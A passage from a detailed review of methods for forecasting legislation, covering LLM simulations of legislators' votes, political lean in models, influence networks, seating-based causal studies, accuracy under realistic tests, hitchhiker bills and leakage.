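Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because its stated training cutoff came before the first vote in their data, which took place on January 16, 2024. Llama's score of 0.793 is therefore the best evidence here of how well a model predicts votes it has not seen. However, the researchers could not verify the cutoff, and the training data may include votes on similar proposals. They also did not test votes from before the cutoff, so they cannot tell how much accuracy falls on unseen votes. Qwen's cutoff is not public, but they think leakage is unlikely because Qwen did slightly worse than Llama.

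Li and colleagues do not report results separately for votes after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. Their personas also draw on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, more than a year after the 117th Congress ended. They did check whether the model was recalling individual members. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 90.8%, and swapping the names of members with opposing views reduced it to 90.1%.

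These small drops suggest that the forecasts did not depend much on recognizing names. But a well-known bill can easily be identified from its content, and the personas still included each member's party. The model could have memorized that Democrats backed the bill and Republicans opposed it without memorizing any individual vote.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked language models to vote on 48 Swiss proposals from March 2021 to March 2026, using short official summaries. It compared votes from before and after the models' release dates, but in public referendums rather than legislatures. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the Swiss public on 97.9% of the proposals. About half of the proposals passed, so random guessing would have matched about half of the results.

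Such a high score could largely reflect memory, as Barmettler acknowledges. Two older models were each tested on eight referendums held after their release. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched 80% of earlier results and 75% of later ones. Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% of earlier results and 62.5% of later ones. Neither drop is statistically significant, but a single referendum changes the later figures by 12.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real decline. It also provides no evidence about whether GPT-5.4 would do as well on new referendums.

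### The models' own political lean

Language models have political tendencies that can distort a simulation. When Kreutner and colleagues removed the persona, both larger models voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Their answers were closest to the positions of Renew and the Socialists and Democrats, the two groups with the highest scores in the persona simulation.

This does not prove that a political lean caused the errors elsewhere. Renew and the Socialists and Democrats vote "for" so often that a model that usually answered "for" would also predict their votes well. A test set with equal numbers of "for" and "against" votes within each group would help separate the two explanations.

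Some models instead tend to reject proposals. In Barmettler's study, xAI's Grok voted "yes" on only 3 of the 48 referendums, and Mistral Large on 8. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so their answers show resistance to change more than a preference for the left or the right. Barmettler also gave 66 models a questionnaire on Swiss policy, and their answers were closest to those of center-left parties, but on the referendums, most models agreed more with centrist and center-right parties.

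In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote as members of the US House on 1,221 measures from 2007 onward. They used ideal-point estimation to place the models on the same scale as real legislators. The models spread across most of the gap between the two parties on the main left–right dimension, but leaned liberal on a second dimension related to civil rights. When the models answered survey questions as ordinary voters, all of them were on the Democratic side.

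Part of this lean comes from instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to tuned and untuned versions of three model families. The untuned versions were mostly near the political center, while all three tuned versions were close to self-described strong Democrats.

A researcher cannot correct for the lean by moving every prediction a fixed distance to the right, because the lean changes with the role and the type of question. The researcher would have to compare simulated and real votes in the same legislature, which again requires past data.

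### Forecasting whether a bill will pass

A researcher can also ask a language model for the probability that a bill will pass, without simulating individual legislators. Le and colleagues did this in a test on 99 bills about AI, and told the model in the prompt that only 2.5% of past US bills on AI had become law.

The 2.5% rate was a poor guide to the test, where 38% of bills were adopted. A forecaster who gave every bill in the test a 2.5% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.37, compared with 0.24 for one who gave every bill a 38% chance. Yet 2.5% might be a sensible starting point for a newly introduced bill. Probabilities that fit a selected set of bills like this one could therefore be far too high in normal use.

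Prediction markets and expert forecasters could provide a stronger comparison than a base rate. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a bill becoming law. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. Kreutner and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues compare language models only with other programs and simple rules, so their results do not show whether a model could beat a market or an expert forecaster.

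For a fair comparison, the model, the market and the experts would have to forecast the same bills on the same day, with the same deadline and definition of passage. The outcomes would also have to come after the model's training cutoff. If the model could search the web, the researchers would need to block market prices and published expert forecasts, since the model could otherwise match their accuracy by copying them.

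## Models of influence among legislators

A lobbyist who can reach only a few members wants to know whose support would persuade others. Researchers have tried to identify these members by building influence networks, graphs whose links represent one member's estimated effect on another. They base the links mainly on which bills members cosponsor or how they vote.

### Networks built from cosponsorship

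One member introduces a bill as its sponsor, and others can sign on as cosponsors. In *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passage*, Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal (2024) found that House bills had about 20 signers on average between 2009 and 2019, and that the average representative signed more than 200 bills per Congress. Members risk little by signing, since they can take credit if the bill passes and lose nothing if it fails. Still, members who often sign the same bills may be allies or may be trading support.

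In 2006, the political scientist James Fowler used bill cosponsorships to measure how connected each member was. Two members have a stronger tie if they sign more bills together, and a bill with few cosponsors counts for more than one with hundreds. The distance between two members is one divided by the strength of their tie. If A and B have a tie of strength 4 and B and C have one of strength 2, the distances are 0.25 and 0.5. A can reach C through B at a distance of 0.75, which is shorter than the distance of 1 from a direct tie of strength 1. Connectedness depends on a member's average shortest distance to everyone else, and Fowler found that it helped predict the passage of amendments.

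Fowler's measure ignores whether the shared bills succeed. Sotoudeh and colleagues instead credit a pair of members when a bill they both signed passes the House. They used House bills from the 111th to 115th Congresses (2009–2019), of which 7% to 13% passed the House, depending on the Congress. Each member's score in a given month is

influence = (passed_D / total_D) / N_D + (passed_R / total_R) / N_R

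The figure total_D is the number of bills the member has signed with each Democrat, summed over all Democrats. The figure passed_D is the same sum for only the bills that passed, and N_D is the number of Democrats in the House. The second half does the same for Republicans. Older bills count for less, and in the main version a bill's weight halves every six months.

For example, suppose the House has 200 Democrats and 235 Republicans, and 15% of a member's shared signatures with each party are on bills that passed. The member's score is 0.15/200 + 0.15/235, or about 0.0014. Apart from the adjustment for party size, the score is close to a success rate, so a member can get a high score by signing bills that were going to pass anyway.

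Sotoudeh and colleagues then scored each bill by its highest-scoring cosponsor and, separately, by the average score of all its cosponsors. They compared the results with three standard measures of centrality, or how well connected a member is. Strength centrality adds up a member's ties, closeness centrality uses the member's distance to everyone else, and eigenvector centrality gives more weight to ties with well-connected members. The table shows how much higher passed bills scored than failed bills.

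| Measure | Highest-scoring cosponsor | Average of cosponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and colleagues' influence score | 24.8% | 13.9% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Closeness centrality | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Strength centrality | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Passed bills had higher influence scores than failed bills in every four-month period. The researchers suspect that the standard measures do poorly because the network links most members to most others.

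The table may exaggerate the new measure's advantage. If centrality scores hardly vary between members, a gap of 0.4% could still separate passed bills from failed ones quite well. An AUC for each measure would allow a fair comparison, but Sotoudeh and colleagues do not report one.

Their scores also contain leakage. A bill that eventually passed counts as a success from the month it was introduced, although half of the successful bills took more than 98 days to pass the House. The most recent bills have the most weight, but a forecaster would not yet know which of them would pass. A bill's own outcome also affects its cosponsors' scores. Sotoudeh and colleagues argue that one bill makes little difference to totals built from many, which is probably right, but the scores also use the future outcomes of all the other recent bills.

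Sotoudeh and colleagues conclude that a bill does better with one very influential cosponsor than with several moderately influential ones. But a bill with more cosponsors has more chances to include a high scorer, which could explain part of the larger gap in the first column. The scores may also reflect the advantages of committee chairs, because the comparison does not control for committee assignments or a bill's subject. The researchers call their measure only a proxy for influence. They have much less confidence in the scores of individual members, which a lobbyist would need when deciding whom to approach, than in the scores of bills, so they chose not to name the most influential members.

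### Influence as a game

Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, estimate influence from votes alone. Their model, a linear influence game, counts a yes vote as +1 and a no vote as −1. For each member, it adds up the votes of colleagues, multiplied by each colleague's influence on that member, and subtracts a personal threshold:

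total = sum of (colleague's influence × colleague's vote) − threshold

The member votes yes if the total is above zero and no if it is below zero. Influence can be negative, in which case one member's yes pushes another toward no. A member with a high threshold needs more positive influence to vote yes.

Since each vote depends on the others, Irfan and Ortiz look for equilibria, which are combinations of votes in which no member would want to switch, given how everyone else is voting. In an invented example with three members, Dana and Eli respond to each other, Fay mostly follows Eli, and nobody responds to Fay.

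| Member | Influence from others | Threshold | Total if the others vote yes | Total if the others vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Eli: 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |
| Eli | Dana: 1 | −0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Fay | Eli: 2, Dana: −1 | 0.5 | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −2 + 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

Three yes votes form an equilibrium because every total in the fourth column is positive. Three no votes form another because every total in the last column is negative. The other six combinations are unstable. For instance, if Dana votes yes and Eli votes no, Dana's total is −1.5, so Dana would switch to no.

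Suppose someone wants all three to vote yes. Irfan and Ortiz call a set of members "most influential" if the desired outcome is the only equilibrium in which those members vote as that outcome requires. They usually look for the smallest such set. Eli qualifies alone, because the only equilibrium in which Eli votes yes is the one where everyone does.

Fay also qualifies, despite influencing no one. Fay votes yes only when Dana and Eli do, so an observer who sees Fay vote yes can infer that they did too. But paying or persuading Fay to vote yes would not change their votes. The definition can therefore select members whose votes reliably indicate the outcome, even if they do nothing to bring it about.

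### The most influential senators

Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, developed the method for learning such a game from real votes. The method uses penalized logistic regression to predict each senator's vote from the votes of the other 99, and many of the influence weights end up at zero. The aim is a game whose equilibria include many of the actual roll calls but few other combinations of votes. Setting every weight and threshold to zero would include all the roll calls, but only because every possible combination of votes would then be an equilibrium.

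Irfan and Ortiz applied the method to several Congresses. The game for the 110th Congress (2007–2009) had 762 links between senators and 310,608 equilibria. That is a minute fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of votes, but still far too many to forecast any particular roll call. For the outcome in which every senator votes yes, they found these most influential sets:

- **101st Congress (1989–1991):** five senators, namely Rockefeller, Sarbanes, Thurmond, Symms and Dole.
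- **110th Congress:** six senators, namely Kerry, Bennett, Sessions, Enzi, Rockefeller and Lautenberg.
- **112th Congress (votes from May 2011 to August 2012):** ten senators, namely Reid, Inouye, Johnson, Sanders, Hagan, Collins, Crapo, DeMint, Reed and Barrasso.

Irfan and Ortiz interpret the larger set in the 112th Congress as a sign of polarization, because leading everyone to agreement would take a broader group. In the 101st Congress, the set included none of the senators with the most links.

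Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the researchers also looked for small groups of senators in the 110th Congress who could bring about that result. When Sherrod Brown, Larry Craig and Elizabeth Dole all vote yes, every remaining equilibrium has at least 60 yes votes and the support of most Democrats. When four Republicans (McCain, McConnell, Coburn and Hutchison) all vote no, none of the remaining equilibria has enough votes to end debate.

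A second experiment with the same game suggests that Brown, Craig and Dole are better as indicators than as leaders. Irfan and Ortiz started with every senator voting no, fixed a few votes at yes, and let the other senators respond until none of them wanted to switch. They tried every group of up to three senators, and none brought the total to 60 yes votes. Among groups of four, 1,189 reached 60 and also won over most Democrats, but in 536 of those groups at least one member would have preferred to vote no.

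When the target outcome was a unanimous yes vote, a similar procedure selected mostly the same senators as the equilibrium method, but never exactly the same set. So in the model, some of the listed senators influence others.

Irfan and Ortiz do not report testing any of these sets on later votes or real events. They could easily have found new roll calls on which all six senators from the 110th Congress voted yes and counted how many colleagues joined them. Even a good result would show only that the six were reliable indicators of how their colleagues would vote. They suggest using the model to study the "gang of six", a bipartisan group of senators who worked on the 2011 debt-ceiling crisis, but leave this for future work. Honorio and Ortiz did measure how well their games predicted votes, using a score closely related to log loss. They chose it because the voting data are observational: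 nobody intervened to change a senator's vote and see who followed.

### Adding ideal points

A linear influence game has no information about the bill, so it makes the same forecast for a tax cut and a climate treaty. Irfan and Gordon (2018), in *The Power of Context in Networks*, added each senator's ideal point and a number for the bill's political leaning:

total = influence from colleagues + (ideal point × bill's leaning) − threshold

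Influence from colleagues can decide a senator's vote when the bill is near the center or the senator is moderate. It matters less on a strongly partisan bill, where the middle term is large for most senators.

Irfan and Gordon trained the model on 308 votes from the first session of the 114th Congress (2015–2017) and tested it on 145 from the second. The model had no estimate of a new bill's leaning, so they used the value from the training bill with the most similar subject labels. The model got 16% of individual votes wrong. This test was easier than a real forecast, because the model predicted each senator's vote from the actual votes of the others on the same bill. Irfan and Gordon also used the second-session votes to choose the model's settings.

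The model can also forecast everyone's vote at once by calculating the equilibria. For the bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, it had a single equilibrium, which matched 91 senators' votes. The older game had 287,400, and the typical one matched 50, about as many as coin flips would. Irfan and Gordon do not compare their forecast with a party-line rule, which could have been right on as many as 90 votes, since the Senate had 54 Republicans and approved the bill by 62 votes to 36. On a bill near the political center, the new model's forecast was much less certain, with 3,242 equilibria.

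In the new model, only four senators, such as Carper, Schumer, Cruz and Peters, were needed to produce a unanimous yes vote, compared with nine in the older game for the same Senate. Since the number of senators needed depends so much on the model, its increase from six to ten between the 110th and 112th Congresses is weak evidence of polarization.

Charles Schumer was a leading Democrat, and Ted Cruz was one of the most conservative Republicans. A bill that both support is probably uncontroversial, so most other senators are likely to support it too. Persuading both of them to back a controversial bill would not make it uncontroversial.

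*Spheres of Legislation*, by Phillips, Irfan and Ostertag-Hill, goes further by letting the influence network vary with the type of bill. Senators may influence each other differently on finance than on defense, as a longer version of the paper explains (Phillips et al., 2021). This approach is more realistic, but it still infers influence from patterns in past votes.

### Why similar votes do not show influence

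Suppose two senators from oil-producing states never speak to each other but both vote to protect the oil industry. Each senator's votes help predict the other's, so a game learned from voting records could easily include a link between them. If someone persuaded one of them to oppose the industry, the other would have no reason to follow.

Honorio and Ortiz found stronger links between senators of the same party than between senators of different parties, but shared beliefs or party leaders could also produce this pattern. Roll-call data record each member's final position but not who decided first, so they would not show who led even if two members did influence each other.

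Including ideal points controls for some of the similarity between legislators that comes from ideology, but not for the effect of a shared local industry or a common donor, which a left–right scale captures poorly.

Another approach is to follow members over time. Cho, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2018), in *Co-evolution of Selection and Influence in Social Networks*, modeled both how senators choose allies and how allies change them. In simplified form, their rule for influence is

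new position = (1 − β) × old position + β × allies' average position

Here β measures how easily a senator changes. A senator at 0.5 with a β of 0.2, whose allies average 1.0, would move to 0.6. Cho and colleagues applied the model to 43 senators who served from the 97th to the 104th Congress (1981–1997). They linked one senator to another if the first had cosponsored at least three of the second's bills.

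The model rated Arlen Specter as the easiest senator to influence, which seems plausible because he switched parties in 2009. Three of its five most influential senators (Byrd, Thurmond and Dole) also appeared on a published list of influential senators. But all three were famous, and many other methods would probably have picked them. Cho and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. Following members over time also does not rule out outside causes, since a recession or a new president could move allies in the same direction.

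*Pulling Closer and Moving Apart*, a study of the Senate from 1973 to 2009, argues that interaction makes senators with the same political identity vote more alike but can drive others apart. *Endogenous Social Connections in Legislatures* models how members of Congress choose their connections and concludes that these connections make them more productive, though this conclusion depends on the assumptions about how members choose.

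Newer software has not removed the problem. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) uses data on cosponsorship networks and ideal points from the 108th to the 119th Congress, which it describes as uncontrolled and observational.

### Seats and offices assigned by rule

Estimates of influence are more convincing when something other than the members' own preferences brought them together. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2018) uses the European Parliament's seating plan. In six of the Parliament's political groups, members who are not group leaders generally sit in alphabetical order, so two members can become neighbors because of their surnames.

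Harmon and colleagues analyzed 3.1 million votes by 1,261 members from 2006 to 2010. Members with similar surnames can have similar backgrounds, so the researchers controlled for how close two surnames were in the alphabet and whether they were identical. They also accounted for members who did not sit in their alphabetical place.

Two members of the same group disagreed on 8.55% of votes on average. Sitting together reduced this by 0.6 percentage points, or about 7%. By comparison, coming from the same country was associated with 5 points less disagreement. The effect of seating was larger in some cases:

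- For two women, or two members from the same country, it was 1.2 to 1.4 points.
- In votes decided by a margin of 1% or less, it was nearly 2 points.

Several checks support a causal interpretation. Group leaders, who do not sit alphabetically, did not vote more alike when their surnames were adjacent. Members who would later sit together but had not yet done so did not vote more alike either. The Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, with different seating plans. Members who had recently sat together in one city disagreed less even when they voted apart in the other, so they were not just copying the person in the next seat. Harmon and colleagues found no effect on members who sat two or more seats apart.

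The study also shows that simply comparing neighbors with other pairs can overstate influence. In the groups that did not use alphabetical seating, neighbors disagreed less than other pairs by about 3 points, five times the causal estimate for the alphabetical groups. The groups differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from like-minded members choosing to sit together. Nothing prevents the same error in an influence network learned from votes or signatures.

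Rogowski and Sinclair (2012), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks*, used the lottery that decides the order in which new members of the US House choose their offices. They studied the 105th to 112th Congresses (1997–2013) and found no evidence that having nearby offices affected members' votes or cosponsorship.

Rogowski and Sinclair's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect of office location. In one test covering the first 150 votes, the estimated effect of being in the same wing of a building was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.13. The plausible range runs up to about 0.33, more than half the estimate for belonging to the same party (0.61). Harmon and colleagues point out that the data cannot even rule out that office location matters more than party for cosponsorship.

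Iceland's parliament has assigned seats by lottery since 1916, and *Roll-Call Voting under Random Seating Assignment* uses this lottery to separate influence from like-mindedness. Random seating is a cleaner design than alphabetical seating, but Harmon and colleagues note that Iceland's strict party discipline makes it hard to study whether legislators who sit together vote alike.

In *The Micro-Geography of Persuasion*, Cohen and Li (2026) report that sitting close together in the US Senate shifts votes by 11.9 percentage points. This is about 20 times the European figure, though the two studies may not measure quite the same thing. The effect disappears beyond 19.6 feet. They also used a computer vision program to identify face-to-face conversations in video of Congress, and found that these were associated with the votes that followed.

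Cohen and Li calculate that 59 consequential bills over 30 years would have had a different outcome with random seating. The count comes from a simulation based on their estimates, so it is only as reliable as the 11.9-point figure, which depends on their assumption that the seating they studied was unrelated to senators' existing views and alliances.

### Following a colleague who knows more

Legislators vote on far more bills than they can study, so they often take cues from colleagues who know the subject. The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested this with field experiments in a state legislature. In an interview on the Niskanen Center podcast episode *When policymakers follow informed expertise*, he discussed the finding that information given to one legislator spreads to their office mates.

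The same episode covers Christian Fong's study of members of Congress who joined a new committee partway through a term. Their usual colleagues began to vote with them more often on that committee's issues. Joining the committee changed the members' access to expertise but not their existing friendships or ideology, so those cannot easily explain the shift. However, committee assignments are not random, so Fong's design is less secure than one based on a lottery.

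These results suggest that a member's influence depends on the subject and on what the member has recently learned. A network with one fixed link between each pair of members would not capture this variation. The version by Phillips and colleagues, whose links vary by type of bill, could capture some of it.

### Comparing the experiments with the networks

The influence game for the 110th Congress has an equilibrium in which six senators vote yes and the other 94 join them. The effects measured in the European Parliament are far smaller. If each of the six affected every other senator as much as neighbors in that parliament affect each other, and the effects added up, each of the 94 would become 3.6 percentage points more likely to vote with the six. That would change three or four votes, which could decide a close bill but would not make the Senate unanimous.

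The same calculation with Cohen and Li's 11.9 points gives about 67 votes. But this assumes that an effect they found only within 19.6 feet holds across the whole chamber, and effects that large are unlikely to simply add up.

Sitting next to someone is also a mild form of contact, and a party leader who offers a committee seat or a respected expert who explains a bill might change more votes than a neighbor does. The seating studies measure the average effect of sitting close together, so they cannot rule out a few unusually influential members. They also do not identify which neighbor changed position. This matters to a lobbyist who wants more yes votes, because the lobbyist gains nothing if two members agree more often only because the supporter has joined the opponent.

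An experiment like Zelizer's could test an influence network directly. Researchers would give information about a bill to randomly chosen legislators, then check whether the colleagues linked to them in the network changed their positions more than other colleagues did. Sotoudeh and colleagues, Irfan and Ortiz, and Irfan and Gordon did not test their networks this way.

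## How accurate the models are under realistic tests

A forecaster must predict an outcome before it happens, for a case the model has not seen, and do better than a simple guess. The table compares the main results described so far on those points, using the strongest simple baseline available for each. It leaves out influence networks, because there is no official record of influence to check them against, and studies without a usable baseline, such as Mizrahi and colleagues' five-country framework.

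| Task | Time of forecast | Test data | Baseline | Model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill survives committee (Yano and colleagues) | Introduction | Later Congress | Always "dies": 828 errors in 6,571 bills | 634 errors | 23% |
| Bill becomes law (Nay) | Introduction | Later Congresses | Chamber's base rate: Brier 0.035 | 0.029 | 17% |
| Bill becomes law (Nay) | Latest version of bill | Later Congresses | Chamber's base rate: Brier 0.035 | 0.021 | 40% |
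| State bill reaches the floor (Eidelman and colleagues) | Introduction | Random split | More common outcome: log loss 0.60 | 0.31 | 48% |
| State bill reaches the floor (Eidelman and colleagues) | Up to floor action | Random split | More common outcome: log loss 0.60 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Committee accepts EU edit (Kristof and colleagues) | After outcomes of other edits to the same law | Random split | Past rate by number of rivals: log loss 0.815 | 0.632 | 22% |
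| Committee accepts EU edit (Kristof and colleagues) | Before committee vote | Later, unseen laws | Past rate by number of rivals: log loss 0.800 | 0.759 | 5% |
| Member's vote in Congress (Kraft and colleagues) | Before vote | Random split | Always "yes": 15.5% errors | 9.4% errors | 39% |
| Member's vote, 2013–2014 (Kornilova and colleagues) | Before vote | Later Congress | Sponsors' parties: 17.7% errors | 16.4% errors | 7% |
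| Member's vote, 2015–2016 (Kornilova and colleagues) | Before vote | Later Congress | Sponsors' parties: 32.9% errors | 29.0% errors | 12% |
| Vote in European Parliament (Kreutner and colleagues) | After debate | Votes after the model's stated training cutoff | Group follows its spokesperson: F1 0.762 | 0.793 | 13% |
| Bill passes the House, GPT-4o (Ludwig and colleagues) | From bill description | Old bills, possibly memorized | Always "fails": 7.4% errors | 8.8% errors | −19% |

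The table uses the version of Kornilova and colleagues' model that did best in cross-validation, because a forecaster could not have known which version would do best later.

Six of the results come from tests on later cases, using information a forecaster could have had well before the decision. Their skill ranges from 5% to 23%. The other results, except GPT-4o's, rely on a random split or on information from late in the process, and their skill ranges from 22% to 73%. The models find real patterns, but someone using them on new cases should expect a modest improvement over a simple guess.

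The percentages are too rough to rank the models, because skill depends on both the score and the baseline. Nay's forecasts at introduction have a skill of 17% by the Brier score but 22% by log loss. Kornilova and colleagues' model has a skill of 52% for 2013–2014 against always predicting "yes", but 7% against a baseline that uses the sponsors' parties. Kraft and colleagues' 39% might also shrink against a party-based rule, which they did not test. The 13% for the European Parliament is based on the F1 score, which is not an error rate, so it is only the share of the gap to a perfect score that the simulation closed.

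### Bills that become law inside other bills

Nay's model, like most models of enactment, counts a bill as a failure unless it becomes law under its own number. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) studied "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills, and found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that, across Congress as a whole, about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so as hitchhikers. The figure counts only complete bills absorbed into other bills during the same Congress, so it leaves out bills that contributed a few sections or came back two years later.

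Part of the explanation is that the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a Senate tax bill can become law only inside a House bill. A model is therefore right to give the Senate bill almost no chance, but the policy in it may still become law through a House bill.

GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, uses a looser definition of success and counts a bill if an enacted law contains at least about a third of its provisions. FreeGovInfo's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law* reports that in 2015–2016 about 3% of bills became law directly, another 1% were identical to a bill that did, and almost 3% more had substantial parts in an enacted bill. Counting all three groups raises the success rate from about 3% to about 7%.

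The correction has grown since then. Among Senate bills that got beyond committee, the number that became law inside other acts rose from 36 (7%) in 2017–2018 to 102 (18%) in 2021–2022 (Volden and Wiseman, *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, 2024). According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, more bills now become law this way than on their own.

By a rough calculation, relabeling hitchhikers as successes could cut the model's skill from 17% to less than 10%. The calculation assumes that Nay's data contain as many hitchhikers as stand-alone laws, about 2,500, and that the model gave each hitchhiker a 4% chance of enactment at introduction. Relabeling them would then raise the model's Brier score from 0.029 to about 0.063 and the baseline's to about 0.068. A model trained on corrected labels might recover some of the lost skill, since hitchhikers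 may have features in common.

The corrected labels, and therefore the number of successes, would also depend on how much text must match for a bill to count as a success. The Center for Effective Lawmaking breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five words and measures how many sequences two texts share, with adjustments for length, dates and companion bills.

Crediting hitchhikers affects measures of individual members less than measures of bills. The Center scores House members' effectiveness with and without hitchhikers, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.9. But the difference is large for a few members. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) describes Joaquin Castro, a Democrat who introduced 30 bills in 2023–2024. None became law on its own, so standard labels would give him no successes, but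 ten became law in large part inside other bills.

### Votes that leaders choose to hold

Models of individual votes are trained only on measures that reached a recorded vote, and party leaders choose most of those. Volden and Wiseman found that in the three Congresses from 2017 to 2022, between 56% and 61% of the House bills that reached the Senate died there without any action, so there are no Senate votes on those bills to train a model on.

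A forecast from June 2026 shows how far support and success can diverge. 535.fyi's *H.R. 5578 — Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* splits a bill's chances into stages:

chance of becoming law = chance of a floor vote × chance of passing if voted on × chance of surviving the later stages

The committee had approved the bill by 44 votes to 0, and its sponsor was a Democrat in a House with a Republican majority. The forecasting site gave the bill about a 10% chance of becoming law. It calculated this from a 17% chance of reaching the House floor, a chance above 99% of passing if it came to a vote, and a 61% chance of becoming law after that. The site also simulated members' votes, using a separate model, and that simulation put the chance of passing a floor vote at 96%.

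The 96% forecast may also be too high. The simulation learned from bills that leaders had brought to the floor, often because they expected them to pass, and the bills they left off may have less support than similar ones that got a vote. Nobody can check the forecast unless leaders schedule votes on those bills.

Leaders' choice of procedure also affects the forecast number of votes. For the same bill and the same members, the site projected 287 yes votes under the House's regular procedure and 357 under the fast procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority. This is probably because leaders reserve the fast procedure for bills with wide support, so the model associates it with more yes votes. The 70-vote difference therefore doesn't show that using the fast procedure would win a bill more votes.

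### Changes in majorities and procedures

A model trained on past data can fail when the legislature changes. Kornilova and colleagues saw this after a change of majority, when new leaders brought up different bills, but such failures can have other causes.

For example, House committee chairs in 2023–2024 had an average of 1.05 of their own bills become law, the lowest figure in data going back to 1973. Volden and Wiseman link the long decline to mid-1990s reforms that gave party leaders more power. A model trained mainly on older Congresses would therefore overestimate the chance that a chair's bill becomes law. The growth of hitchhiking has a similar effect, because a kind of bill that once passed alone may now pass inside the annual defense act, and the model will count it as a failure.

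Good average calibration can hide changes in accuracy from one Congress to the next. 535.fyi's *Track record* describes tests on the five Congresses from 2015 to 2024, each with models trained on earlier Congresses. For senators' votes, the stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the whole period, but by 6 to 9 points in individual Congresses. Some of that increase comes from smaller samples. The rest would mean that the forecasts were too high in some Congresses and too low in others, and that these errors partly canceled out when the Congresses were combined.

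Forecasters can retrain their models often and give recent years more weight, but few recent bills have become law. The 118th Congress enacted only 274 laws, many of which named post offices. Training a model only on the latest Congress therefore gives it too few examples of major legislation, but going back 20 years adds data from when Congress worked differently.

### Leakage

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compiles reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Leakage also occurs in research on legislative outcomes, where some cosponsor scores include later outcomes and language models may have memorized results.

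In the Centre for Public Impact's *Inside the legislation lab* (2017), Nay expressed surprise at how often members reintroduced the same content in successive Congresses. If researchers shuffle bills from several Congresses, the training data can also include a later copy of a test bill, along with its fate. Testing only on Congresses later than those in the training data prevents this, and the model can still legitimately learn from older copies.

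Bulk introductions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. On March 29, 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, none of which advanced. If researchers tested a model on a random fifth of all bills and trained it on the rest, about 104 of Biggs's bills would be in the test data. The model could predict those correctly by learning to recognize the batch. Volden and Wiseman avoid a similar distortion in their effectiveness scores by counting all 521 as one bill.

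### Forecasts published in advance

Forecasters can largely avoid leakage by publishing dated predictions before the outcomes are known and keeping all of them on record. Several organizations have sold or published live forecasts of legislation, but their descriptions of these forecasts rarely include the record of predictions and outcomes needed to judge them.

GovTrack began publishing estimates of bills' chances in 2012, according to its *About Us* page. It first used its own method and later published scores "for some years" from Skopos Labs, a company that Nay helped found. GovTrack's account of the feature does not compare those scores with what happened to the bills.

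Skopos Labs also ran PredictGov, a website that updated its forecasts daily. PredictGov gave the 2017 bill to replace the Affordable Care Act only a 15% chance of enactment, so Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?* reported that it "foresaw" the bill's failure. This example adds almost nothing to Nay's tests on past Congresses, which are good evidence that the general method had some skill.

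According to the same article, no more than 6% of bills become law. PredictGov gave the health bill a 15% chance, rating it more likely to pass than most. A forecaster who gave it a 6% chance would have had a better Brier score, 0.004 compared with PredictGov's 0.023. If the bill had become law, PredictGov's developers could have correctly replied that events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

PredictGov also gave scores of 40% or more only to bills with little or no controversy, so by the article's standard it would have predicted the failure of every controversial bill that failed. The article appeared before the House passed a revised version of the health bill in May 2017, though the bill never became law.

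Testing a 15% forecast takes many bills, because a single bill will probably fail whether its real chance is 15% or the base rate of 4%. If 100 bills each have a 15% chance and their fates are independent, about 15 should become law, and the number will usually fall between 8 and 22. If their real chance is only 4%, the number will rarely be above 8, so 100 such forecasts could show whether the model's warning is more useful than the base rate.

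FiscalNote, the company where Eidelman and colleagues worked, made bolder claims. Leopold (2014) reported in *Startup Launches Legislative Prediction Engine* that the company had launched Prophecy, a product that estimated whether a bill would reach the floor and become law. The NYU Center for Data Science reported the company's claim of more than 95% accuracy for bills in Congress and the states, and Above the Law, a legal news site, reported a claim of more than 94%.

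Neither figure comes with a baseline or a forecast date. A model that always predicted failure would have been right for 98% of the measures in the 118th Congress. State lawmakers enact over 30% of bills, so 95% accuracy on the day of introduction would be remarkable there. But FiscalNote's own researchers predicted floor action with 86% accuracy, and reached 94% only by adding events from later in the process.

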